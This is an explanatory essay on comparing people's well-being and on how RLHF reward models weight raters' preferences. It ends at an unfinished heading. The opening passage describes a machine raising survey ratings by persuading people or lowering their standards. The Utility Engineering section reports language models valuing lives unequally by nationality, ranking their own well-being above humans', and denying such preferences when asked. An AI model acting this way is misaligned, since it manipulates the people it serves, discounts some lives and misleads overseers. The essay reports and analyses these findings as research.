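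A developer can improve the proxy by asking people later, and about their sleep, friends and work instead of the conversation. That would have caught the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found. The answers still wouldn't be safe to maximise, because a machine can raise someone's rating from 6 to 7 by improving her life, lowering her standards or persuading her to give a higher number, and it gets the same reward each time. The survey is more useful if the developer doesn't use it in training. Training then doesn't reward the machine for influencing the answers, and if they start to fall, the developer has a reason to stop and find out why.

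## Can one person's well-being be compared with another's?

Even if each person's steps from 0 to 10 on the satisfaction scale stood for equal amounts of satisfaction, Ben's 6 could still mean something different from Ann's 6, because she may save 10 for total bliss while he gives it to any good week. To add their answers, a machine needs a rate for converting his points into hers. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the same gap, because it puts no limits on the weights in the sum.

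An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or gains more. People make these judgements all the time. A nurse with two patients goes first to the one in worse pain, and a parent with one spare ticket gives it to the child who will enjoy the show more. But many economists have denied that such judgements have any scientific basis.

### Two people and five holidays

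Ann and Ben have to take one of five holidays together. The table gives their preference utilities, which we worked out separately for each from their choices between gambles.

| Holiday | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's figures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Y | 10 | 17 | 27 | 44 |
| Z | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| W | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| V | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

X has the higher total by one point. Doubling Ben's figures doesn't change his preferences, just as doubling Carla's didn't change hers in the choice between a bus and a pool, but it gives Y the higher total.

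Let k be the number by which we multiply Ben's figures. X has the highest sum if k is below about 1.11, Y if k is between 1.11 and 3.33, and Z if k is above 3.33. W and V never have the highest sum, because X is at least as good as W for both people and Y is better than V for both.

We can't learn k from Ben's choices, since he would make the same choices whatever k was. Asking what each person would pay doesn't reveal k either. If Ben would pay £400 to get Y instead of X and Ann would pay only £100 to prevent it, he may care more or he may just be richer. And if Ann gets her way whenever they argue, she may care more or she may just be more stubborn.

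### Robbins and the Brahmin

*An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, by the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), makes the best-known case against comparing people's well-being. Robbins argued that economists can observe what Ann prefers but can't test whether her satisfaction is greater than Ben's. Introspection doesn't help, because each can look only into their own mind. An economist who recommends taxing the rich because the poor will gain more from the money is therefore assuming that people have similar capacities for satisfaction. Robbins thought this assumption belonged to ethics, not science.

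In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), Robbins explained how he had reached this view. He had read of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principle that everyone counts equally, on the grounds that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he knew of no way to prove him wrong. In the holiday example, the Brahmin's claim is that his own k is 10.

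Robbins was happy to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, provided nobody called it a scientific finding, though he is often remembered as wanting to abolish comparisons. In the same comment, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists "very slender". Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, identifies a group of economists who also accepted that comparisons are value judgements and used them in policy anyway. Another group kept them as part of scientific economics.

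Robbins had a good argument that observation can't prove the Brahmin wrong, but it doesn't follow that the Brahmin's claim is meaningless. People understand the claim well enough to find it offensive, and most of them think it is false.

### What each kind of comparison permits

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how a group could rank options without comparing its members' well-being. He assumed that we know only the order in which each person ranks the options, so Ben's 8 for X could equally well be 1 or 9. He proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. Second, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, which economists call independence of irrelevant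 alternatives. Third, nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three friends rank three films ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's problem remains even if we have everyone's full preference utilities. Unless we can also compare those utilities between people, dictatorship is the only kind of rule left. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain Sen's classes of comparability to engineers who build systems for sharing out electricity, water or road space. They require a rule to respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence, and not jump when the figures change slightly. The table shows which rules remain in each class, and what each would choose for Ann and Ben if their figures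 were comparable in that way.

| What we can compare between people | Example | Rules permitted | Holiday chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | One person decides | X or W (Ann), Z (Ben) |
| Levels only | In X, Ben is worse off than Ann | Judge by one position, such as the worst-off person | Y |
| Differences only | Ann gains more from X over Y than Ben loses | A weighted sum | X, with equal weights |
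| Levels and differences | Both of the above | The average, adjusted for inequality | X or Y |

If we can compare only levels of well-being, we know who is worse off but not by how much. We could then rank outcomes by the level of the best-off person or of the one in the middle. But if we also require that moving something from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes matters worse, we can rank outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person. Y then ranks above X, because the lower level is 10 in Y and 8 in X.

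If we can compare only differences in well-being, we can add 100 to all of Ben's figures without changing anything we know. Ranking the holidays by total well-being still gives the same order. But the worst-off rule would now rank X above Y, because Ann would be the worse-off person in both. We therefore can't use that rule when only differences are comparable, since its ranking can change when nothing we know has changed.

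A designer who can make both kinds of comparison can take the average and subtract a fraction g of half the gap between Ann and Ben. X then scores 14 – 6g and Y scores 13.5 – 3.5g. Setting g to 0 gives the utilitarian ranking, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-off rule. Y ranks higher than X when g is above 0.2.

A utilitarian therefore needs k to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, but she never has to say whether Ann is happier than Ben.

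### Imagining being someone else

One proposal is to ask people to imagine being someone else, with that person's situation and tastes instead of their own. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being a different person in another. Harsanyi's impartial observer has preferences of this kind.

Suppose Carla thinks that being Ann in Z is just as bad as being Ben in W, and that being Ann in X is just as good as an even chance of being Ben in Z or Ben in W. That gamble is worth 10 on Ben's scale, so 0 to 20 on Ann's scale corresponds to 0 to 10 on his. Each of Ben's points is worth two of Ann's, so k is 2 and Y has the higher total. If David agrees with Carla's first judgement but thinks that being Ann in X is just as good as being Ben in Z, his k is 1 and X has the higher total.

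This method gives a single scale only if everyone has the same extended preferences. Harsanyi expected people to agree if they knew enough about the causes of each other's preferences. If Carla had Ann's genes and upbringing, she would react to the holidays exactly as Ann does. But Carla can learn from that only what each of them prefers, not how a gain to one compares with a gain to the other.

Carla also brings her own values to the comparison. If she is devout, she may prefer being a miserable believer to being a cheerful atheist, even though the atheist may have more well-being. If she sets all her values aside, she has no basis for choosing. And a machine that tried to combine Carla's extended preferences with David's would have to decide how much weight to give each, which is the problem it started with.

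Imagining ourselves in other people's places still helps us make rough comparisons of their well-being. Almost anyone would rather be a person with a mosquito bite than a person with a kidney stone, whoever the two people are. Experienced nurses are probably better at such comparisons than the rest of us. But we can't use imagination to detect small differences, such as between 1.1 and 1.2.

### Similar bodies, similar feelings

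If Ann and Ben each touch a hot pan, they both pull their hands away and swear. The same kinds of nerve carry the signal to the same parts of the brain, and the same drugs dull the pain. The simplest explanation is that they feel something similar, so without evidence of a difference we should assume k is close to 1. Evidence can change the estimate. For example, some people are born unable to feel pain, so we don't give them equal weight when we share out anaesthetics.

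Robbins would say that we have assumed the similarity rather than observed it. But we also rely on similar bodies and behaviour to conclude that Ben feels anything at all. Someone who accepts this as evidence that he is in pain can't dismiss it as worthless for judging how bad the pain is.

This approach works best for pain and other simple feelings. It suits hedonism better than the other theories of well-being, since no one has found a nerve for more complex desires, such as wanting strangers to have clean water. It is also far too imprecise to yield an exact number. If all of Ben's feelings had always been 12% stronger than Ann's, he might behave just as he does now. Yet if their figures are otherwise on the same scale, a 12% difference is enough to change the best holiday from X to Y.

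The philosopher Christian List reached a similar conclusion in 2003 by comparing the problem with translation. W. V. Quine had argued that everything we could observe about the speakers of an unknown language would fit more than one way of translating it. List argued that evidence about choices and reactions likewise fits more than one way of comparing utilities, however much of it we collect. He thought we could still make comparisons by choosing one scale, either by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable or by giving certain situations an ethical significance, for example by treating everyone whose basic needs are met as equally well off. These assumptions can be reasonable even though observation alone can't establish them.

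This seems right, so a designer who programs a machine to treat equal activity in certain nerves as equal pain should be ready to defend that assumption. Observing what people do will never provide the machine with evidence against it.

### Putting everyone on the same scale by formula

Another approach is to choose a formula that gives everyone a scale of the same size. The oldest such formula is the zero-one rule, or range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Variance normalisation instead divides each person's figures by their standard deviation, which measures how far the figures typically lie from their average. The standard deviation is about 8.94 for Ann and 7.04 for Ben.

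| Holiday | Same range | Same range, without Z | Same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.40 | 1.47 | 3.37 |
| Y | 1.35 | 1.50 | 3.53 |
| Z | 1.00 | – | 2.84 |
| W | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| V | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.42 |

Ann's and Ben's figures both run from 0 to 20, so X still wins when they are given the same range. Now suppose the airline cancels its flights to Z, Ben's favourite, which they weren't going to choose anyway. Ben's best remaining option is Y, at 17. Stretching his shorter range to reach 1 makes each of his points count for more, so Y wins and Ben gets a better holiday than he would have if Z were still available.

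This breaks the condition of independence. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and point out that it invites manipulation, since anyone who can change an irrelevant option can change the result. Ben can also exaggerate. With the original figures, if he claims that Y is worth 20 to him instead of 17, his range stays the same and Y beats X by 30 to 28.

Sen doubted that the rule was fair, because "there are other systems with comparable symmetry". We could instead set the worst option at 0 and make each person's figures add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) accept that many formulas are possible but argue that variance normalisation is the best. They focus on comparing moral theories, where the same problem arises, and think their arguments are also relevant to comparing people.

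Their standard is "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the sum, so we can measure a person's say by how far their figures are from indifference. If we treat Ben's five figures as a point in five-dimensional space, the nearest point of indifference gives every holiday his average, 11. The distance between the two points is

√(3² + 6² + 9² + 11² + 1²) ≈ 15.7

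Ann's distance is 20, so she has more influence than Ben on the original sum. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Making the distances equal gives Y.

The argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way; if distance instead means the largest gap on any one option, the same reasoning supports the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second argument based on voting power, which favours variance normalisation if we count how much each vote achieves as well as how often it is decisive. They also have a strong objection to the zero-one rule. The rule gives a lot of influence to anyone who regards every option as either fine or intolerable, and very little to someone with moderate views about most options and extreme views about one or two.

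Variance normalisation also violates independence. If we delete V, which Ann and Ben both rank below Y, the standard deviations become 8.29 and 7.85, and X now beats Y by 3.43 to 3.37.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fixing each person's scale once, using every option that might come up, so that cancelling one flight makes no difference. Their main reason is that a decision can then matter more to one person than to another, whereas a formula applied separately to each decision treats the stakes as equal for everyone. Their other reason is that applying the formula separately can rank options in a circle. With only two options, giving everyone the same range or variance amounts to majority voting, which produced the circle with the three films. But a scale based on all possible options needs a probability for each, because an option that hardly ever arises should count for little.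 Someone has to choose these probabilities, and the choice can decide between X and Y, since giving V a probability of zero has the same effect as deleting it.

Whether equal say is the right standard depends on what the formula is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes and don't choose between them. The formula could describe how strong people's preferences really are. It could treat people fairly by ignoring real differences in strength, so that someone with very strong preferences can't dominate every decision. Or it could help a group reach agreement when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger.

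Equal say is a poor measure of well-being, though it is an attractive idea for a committee. Suppose a nurse has time either to bring Ann morphine or to retune Ben's radio. If these are the only options, both formulas score them equally. Fixing the scales over all possible options corrects this, because Ben's scale then includes getting morphine when he is in pain, which he would care about far more than his radio. But if Ben can't feel pain and has only mild preferences about anything, the formula will still scale them up to match Ann's.

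Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report that the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare utilities that represent strength of preference. They reply that their own formulas are counterexamples. But Hausman was using the rule to argue against the preference theory of well-being, not recommending it as a measure. He thought that if well-being consisted in satisfied preferences, we would have to compare people by how far up their own rankings they were, and that this gives unacceptable results. If anything, the other formulas strengthen his larger point, because we can't choose between them on the basis of Ann's and Ben's preferences.

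### A common unit

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a test for whether people's utilities share a unit. It begins with a simple case in which each person's utility is the amount they have of some good, such as money, plus a number for everything else. One more pound then adds 1 to anyone's utility, and a gain of 5 is always as good for them as five more pounds.

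They extend this idea to any standard way of changing an outcome, such as increasing everything a household consumes by the same proportion or moving probability from bad results to good ones. Write φₜ(x) for the outcome x after adding t units of the change. It is a common unit if, for every person s,

uₛ(φₜ(x)) = uₛ(x) + t

We can describe the change without mentioning anyone's preferences, much as we can describe a metre without mentioning anyone's height.

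A common unit doesn't always exist. It requires utilities to be smooth, meaning they change gradually with the outcome and are never completely flat. It also requires that, at every outcome, some small change would benefit everyone. If Ann and Ben are dividing a fixed cake and each wants as much as possible, no change benefits both unless we also allow outcomes with a bigger cake.

The exact test uses each person's gradient, a list of how fast her utility rises as each feature of the outcome increases. Apart from a technical condition, a common unit exists exactly when no weighted sum of the gradients equals zero, where the weights must add up to 1 but can be negative. Suppose Ann and Ben rank all outcomes the same way, but Ann's utility is always twice Ben's. Weights of –1 for Ann and 2 for Ben then give zero, so their utilities have no common unit. This makes sense because any change that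 adds 1 to Ben's utility adds 2 to Ann's.

Caradonna and Raines prove that if a common unit exists, a planner has to rank outcomes by the plain sum of well-being, provided she uses only the comparisons the unit supports, treats people alike, and satisfies Arrow's other conditions in a suitable form. The unit gives a reason for comparing differences in well-being, whereas in Sen's classes their comparability was an assumption.

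But the same people can have more than one common unit, and different units can lead to different choices. Suppose Ann and Ben can also choose gambles between holidays. One unit that passes the test is a move from V to Y. This move adds 10 to Ann's figure and 7 to Ben's, so we divide her figures by 10 and his by 7 to make it worth 1 to both. Y then has a higher total than X, 3.43 to 3.14. Another unit that passes is a move to Y from a gamble with a 75% chance of V and a 25% chance of W. This move adds 5 to Ann's figure and 9.5 to Ben's, and when we divide by those numbers instead, X has a higher total than Y, 4.84 to 3.79.

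Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical considerations, and that they don't claim to measure the happiness people actually feel. But their result narrows the choice. If people's preferences over gambles are diverse enough, the only utilities with a common unit are rescaled preference utilities, logarithms of preference utilities measured from the worst outcome, and blends of the two. This excludes the square roots that Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi allowed, but it does not determine Harsanyi's weights.

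It also warns against using money as the common scale. In one of its examples, a government can raise the same revenue by increasing the price of either of two goods. Measured in money, three households' total loss is smaller under the second increase (1.31 versus 1.55), but these money figures have no common unit. If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the first increase does less harm (0.65 versus 0.88). This unit treats 1% more consumption as the same gain for a rich household as for a poor one. Many people will find that fairer than counting pounds, but it is a judgement about well-being that the mathematics neither supports nor refutes.

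The test also rules out one version of the Brahmin's claim by assumption. If two people rank every outcome in the same way, a common unit makes their utilities rise and fall by the same amounts, even if one of them feels everything ten times as strongly. That is a reasonable rule for a planner who wants to treat people alike, but it doesn't show that the Brahmin was wrong about his feelings.

### Meaningless, unknowable or rough

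People who say we can't compare well-being may mean that comparisons are meaningless, that they are meaningful but we can never know which are true, or that we can make them only roughly. These claims have different consequences for a machine that must make exact trade-offs.

If comparisons are meaningless, k has no true value and total well-being isn't a quantity. The machine will still run, but its programmer will have chosen the k that decides between Ann and Ben. (A reward model that merges many raters' choices into one score also has such a number built in.) The machine can reject W and V without comparing one person's well-being with another's. To choose among the rest, it needs a rule that gives the same result for every k.

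One such rule, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains over a benchmark. If the benchmark is 0 for both, Y scores 10 × 17 = 170 and X scores 20 × 8 = 160. Doubling Ben's figures doubles both scores, so Y still wins. But the result depends on the benchmark. Suppose that if they failed to agree, Ann could go away on her own, which would be worth 5 to her. X then scores 15 × 8 = 120 and Y scores 5 × 17 = 85. Ann's option of going alone has changed the result to X, the holiday she prefers.

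Engineers have good uses for rules like this. When too many solar panels feed a local grid, the operator has to limit how much each household supplies. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) do not assume that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. They move each household the same fraction of the way from a fallback to the best it could have if it didn't share the grid. If two households could generate 10 and 4 kilowatts, the grid can take 7, and the fallback is zero, they may generate 5 and 2. If the fallback is the 2 kilowatts each household uses itself, they may generate 4.4 and 2.6.

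The operator can publish these reference points and let people argue about them, which is an advantage over hiding a guess about people's feelings in the weights. But she is now deciding what households are entitled to. The rule is a sensible way to share a grid, but it doesn't maximise well-being. It treats someone who depends on a dialysis machine the same as someone heating a pool, unless she gives them different reference points.

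If comparisons are meaningful but unknowable, the machine might treat k like any other uncertain fact and maximise the expected sum. Suppose k is equally likely to be ½ or 2, which averages 1.25. With Ann's figures fixed and Ben's multiplied by 1.25, Y beats X by 31.25 to 30. But we could equally well fix Ben's figures and multiply Ann's by 2 or ½, which also averages 1.25, and then X beats Y by 33 to 29.5. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, but the first assumes that we know the strength of Ann's feelings and are unsure only of Ben's, and the second assumes the opposite.

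The obvious remedy, being equally unsure about both people, requires us to say on which scale their feelings are equally strong as far as we know. The machine will choose X if we give their feelings the same range, but Y if we give them the same standard deviation. Knowing nothing about k is therefore almost as bad for the machine as k not existing.

The claim that comparisons are rough is the most plausible of the three, at least for pain and pleasure. Similar bodies, similar behaviour and informed imagination all give us some evidence of how people's feelings compare, but none gives an exact ratio. Sen defended a view of this kind, pointing out that we can be sure the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned, without being able to put an exact number on either. For preference utilities with no further evidence, however, the claim that comparisons are meaningless seems right.

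Suppose we are confident only that k lies between 0.8 and 1.5. We can then rule out Z as well as W and V, since Z wins only when k is above 3.33. We can't choose between X and Y, and there may be nothing wrong with tossing a coin or letting Ann and Ben work it out. A rough range for k is good enough for most public decisions. For example, a health service can put treating kidney stones ahead of treating mosquito bites without an exact k.

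A machine that can adjust its plans finely will run into uncertainty about how to compare people's well-being much more often. Suppose it has 100 hours of help to divide between Ann and Ben, each person's gain is the square root of the hours they receive, and k is the weight given to Ben's gain relative to Ann's. The best share for Ben is k²/(1 + k²), which is 39% if k is 0.8 and 69% if k is 1.5. If each extra hour helped as much as the last, the machine would do best to give Ann everything when k is below 1 and Ben everything when it is above 1. A careful charity could choose a nearly even split from the same evidence. The machine can do that too, but only if its designer tells it to stop treating one value of k as exact, and its objective is then no longer a single total.

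## What happens when AI systems combine many people's preferences?

Developers who use RLHF can train a chatbot without deciding how Ann's well-being compares with Ben's. Fitting one reward model to many raters' choices still gives some people's preferences more weight than others', but the fitting method determines the weights, so nobody has to choose them. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists put most of their effort into working out what the objective is, while engineers usually take it as given and ask how to compute the best policy for it. This difference may explain why the weighting gets so little attention.

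### How a reward model counts raters

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that a rater's liking for an answer is a fixed utility plus some random noise, and that she picks whichever answer comes out higher at that moment. If answer A is better for her than answer B by d, she picks A with probability

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This is 50% when d is 0, about 88% when d is 2 and about 98% when d is 4.

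Suppose 60% of raters favour A by 2 and the other 40% favour B by 4. The average is 0.6 × 2 – 0.4 × 4 = –0.4, so a utilitarian who accepts these figures would choose B. But the developer sees only which answer won each comparison. The majority picks A 88.1% of the time and the minority picks it 1.8% of the time, so A wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

or 53.6% of comparisons, against 46.4% for B. A single reward model can't represent two groups. It settles on the one gap that predicts 53.6%, which is about 0.14 in A's favour, and a chatbot trained to give the highest-scoring answer will give A every time.

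The minority loses because strong preferences look almost the same in the data as much stronger ones. Someone who favours B by 4 already picks it 98% of the time, so favouring it by 40 could add only two percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an extreme case in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by a larger amount. The 70% pick their option 73.1% of the time, so it wins 51.2% of all comparisons even if the 30% never pick it. The fitted reward therefore favours that option however much the 30% stand to lose.

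They also show that if every rater's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of an answer, and the differences between the answers in a pair follow a bell curve, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' utilities. A rater's weight is the average of p(1 – p) over the pairs, where p is her probability of picking a given answer. When her utilities for the two answers differ by 2, p(1 – p) is about 0.105, and when they differ by 4, it is about 0.018. A rater who is nearly certain on pairs like these therefore gets about a sixth of the weight of one who is fairly sure.

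So far we have treated the majority's 2 and the minority's 4 as amounts of the same thing, which the Bradley-Terry model allows only because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose the minority actually favours B by just 2 but pays closer attention, so that its noise is half as large. Choices depend on the gap divided by the noise, and 2 divided by 0.5 is 4. The minority would make the same choices as before, and the developer would have the same data, but the average would now favour A by 0.4.

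In effect, the method uses consistency to measure strength of feeling. A rater may be consistent because she cares a lot, but she may also find the question easy or always pick the longer answer. The amount of noise in a rater's choices plays the same role as k did for Ann and Ben, so a developer who assumes the noise is equal for everyone has made an interpersonal comparison.

### Points for every win

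Aouad and colleagues report that in 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that standard reward learning, when trained on many people's pooled preferences, ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins.

Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and all of them always choose according to their rankings. If each rater gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it, A gets 120 points, B gets 60 + 80 = 140, and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 raters prefer A to B. A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the same order, because its scores have to predict the correct number of wins for each answer. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A wins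 by 60 to 40.

Therefore, if the developer also shows raters a third answer that hardly anyone wants, this can change whether the chatbot says A or B. This violates Arrow's condition of independence, as did the formulas that rescaled Ann's and Ben's figures. But here nobody chose the formula, and the people who decide which answers to compare may not realise they are influencing the result.

### Counting only who wins

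Aouad and colleagues propose a small change to the training. The usual loss trains the model to match how often each answer wins, while their "sign estimator" trains it only to put the more popular answer of each pair ahead. The two methods rank the answers the same way when there is only one pair. They can differ when one model has to fit thousands of pairs and can't match them all, because the usual loss may get the winner of a close pair wrong in order to match the margin of a lopsided one.

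The method ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person who favours answer A over answer B by 1 more than average, for example, someone else must favour it by 1 less. If the two answers have the same average utility, these differences cancel and each answer wins half of the comparisons. Raising A's average utility relative to B's makes every rater more likely to pick A, so A wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher.

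Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with n comparisons, the error in the direction of the fitted utilities shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(–1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. They compare this with earlier methods of similar generality, whose error shrinks like n^(–1/d) when answers have d features. With ten features, those methods would need about a thousand times as much data to halve the error.

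To test the method, the researchers simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers calculated each person's utilities from these probabilities and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, standard training missed the true direction by about 63° and the sign estimator by about 41°. The fitted reward disagreed with the average on about 13% of pairs under standard training and under 8% with the sign estimator. Another method, which sorts raters into groups and requires a record of who made each choice, did best with two groups but still did worse than the sign estimator.

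This is a real improvement, and it came even though the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry condition. But the experiment derived the "true" utilities from choice probabilities by assuming that everyone is equally noisy, so it couldn't test that assumption. The estimator also doesn't help in the 60/40 case. The average there is –0.4, with the majority 2.4 above it and the minority 3.6 below, so the spread isn't symmetric. A wins most of the comparisons, and the sign estimator picks A too. Such asymmetry seems likely whenever a few people have a lot at stake, as when a group picks a recipe and one guest has a severe allergy, and those are the cases in which a utilitarian most wants strength of preference to count.

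No method can always recover the average from pooled comparisons. A result of 53.6% for A could come from our two groups, whose average favours B, or from a hundred identical people who all favour A by 0.14.

### Answering as a random rater would

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what standard RLHF does. It measures how much a model benefits each person compared with choosing between two answers at random, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. If the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, everyone does exactly as well, on average, as if the model picked a rater at random for each question and answered as that rater would.

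In the 60/40 case, such a model gives A 53.6% of the time. Compared with tossing a coin, this lowers average utility by about 0.014 (0.036 × 0.4), while always giving B would raise it by 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). Training the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer every time makes things worse, because it would then always give A, which lowers average utility by 0.2 compared with the coin toss.

Their theorem about efficiency concerns how total welfare would change if the developer gave one piece of training data slightly more weight. Under standard RLHF, these effects average out to zero over all the data. If the weights maximised total welfare, each effect would be zero separately. Suppose the data come equally from two raters, and that more weight on Ana's choices would raise welfare at a rate of 3 while more weight on Ben's would lower it at a rate of 3. The average is zero, so RLHF would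 make no further correction, even though shifting weight from Ben to Ana would raise total welfare.

The developer has to know who made each choice to find such improvements. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that weighting raters individually can recover any weighted average of their preferences, whereas pooling them anonymously leads to at most one result. The developer still has to choose which weighted average to aim for. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights in that average, and Wojtowicz and colleagues take them as given.

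They also used real choices from four areas to calculate how much welfare is lost when a random person decides. Standard RLHF gives the same result if each rater always answers a given question the same way and supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question. The margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 1 would mean everyone agreed.

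| Choices about | Welfare lost compared with the best possible | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. It has no limit in principle, because a small group can care enormously about something that everyone else mildly opposes. None of the four datasets was that extreme, but the percentages still depend on putting everyone's utilities on one scale.

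An advantage of letting a random person decide is that nobody gains by lying. RLHF loses this advantage with ordinary, noisy raters, because they can exaggerate their preferences by answering more consistently than they honestly would. If the majority in our example picked A every time, A's share would rise from 53.6% to 60.7%.

### When someone has to write the rule down

When a local electricity grid has too many solar panels, any software that decides whose output to cut needs an explicit rule. The operator can't leave that choice to a model-fitting method.

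Suppose two houses can each generate 10 kilowatts. One is near the substation and the other is far away, where each kilowatt raises the voltage twice as much. The grid is safe as long as the near house's output plus twice the far house's output is at most 18.

| Rule | Near house | Far house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Largest product | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Same fraction of capacity | 6 | 6 | 12 |

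Which rules the operator may use depends on what she can compare. Adding up kilowatts maximises welfare only if a kilowatt is worth the same to both households. If it is worth three times as much to the far household, total welfare is highest when that household gets 9 kilowatts and the near one gets none. The other two rules give the same result whatever a kilowatt is worth to each household.

Matt and colleagues, who move every household the same fraction of the way from a fallback to its best possible result, show that four schemes already in the engineering literature are all versions of their rule. The schemes differ only in what they treat as each household's entitlement:

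- One counts from zero, so that everyone keeps the same share of their potential output.
- Another first lets each household cover its own use, and then shares out what is left to sell.
- A third gives everyone the same right to export, however many panels they own.
- The last cuts everyone by the same number of kilowatts.

Matt and colleagues simulated a day on a small grid modelled on a neighbourhood in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, with five households and a new decision every 15 minutes. At noon, maximising the total and maximising the product both cut some households much more than others, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. That distance has nothing to do with how much someone needs electricity, so a household at the end of the line might reasonably complain about either rule.

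Writing a rule down also makes mistakes easier to find. Hall and colleagues consider a designer who minimises the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. If one plan gives two people losses of 1 and 2, and another gives them losses of 3 each, the designer would choose the second plan because the losses are equal, even though both people lose more. Anyone who reads the formula can find this problem before the system is running. It is much harder to find out which raters a reward model has discounted.

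### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Reward models give weight to the people who express preferences, and language models may also give weight to the people those preferences are about, such as patients or flood victims. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such weights by giving 23 language models pairs of possible states of the world, drawn from 500 descriptions, and asking them to choose one from each pair. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, to cancel out any bias towards the first option, and repeated it to see how often the answer changed.

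They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that a model's probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) – μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. This works much like the Bradley-Terry model but lets some outcomes produce noisier choices than others. It described larger models better than smaller ones, and the largest had a less than 1% chance of preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

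To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two groups of lives are worth the same to a model if they have the same utility, U. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar comparison of years of healthy life, it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

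If these figures reflect how a model would act, they are alarming, and they violate the utilitarian principle that everyone counts equally. But they are very sensitive to the value of a. When two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. If a is 1, a difference of 0.23 means that 1.26 lives in one country are worth one in the other. If a is 0.1, the same difference gives a rate of 10 to 1. A model whose answers depend little on the number of people will therefore seem extremely biased by nationality even if it only slightly favours one country.

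The utility curve also rises as much from 1 life to 10 as from 100 to 1,000, so even a model with the same curve for every country would not be maximising the total number of lives. The wording of the questions makes the answers harder to interpret. The prompt calls the options "observations about the state of the world", so a model could prefer one because of what it suggests about the rest of the world.

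The evidence that larger models give more consistent answers is stronger than the evidence for any particular exchange rate. A hospital that wants to use a model to help set priorities should test it on realistic decisions and include "treat them equally" as an option.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated with profiles drawn from US census data. This would replace values that nobody chose with values that people could debate. But someone would still have to combine the citizens' preferences, and an assembly of Americans may not value Japanese lives equally either.

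### Protecting the worst-off

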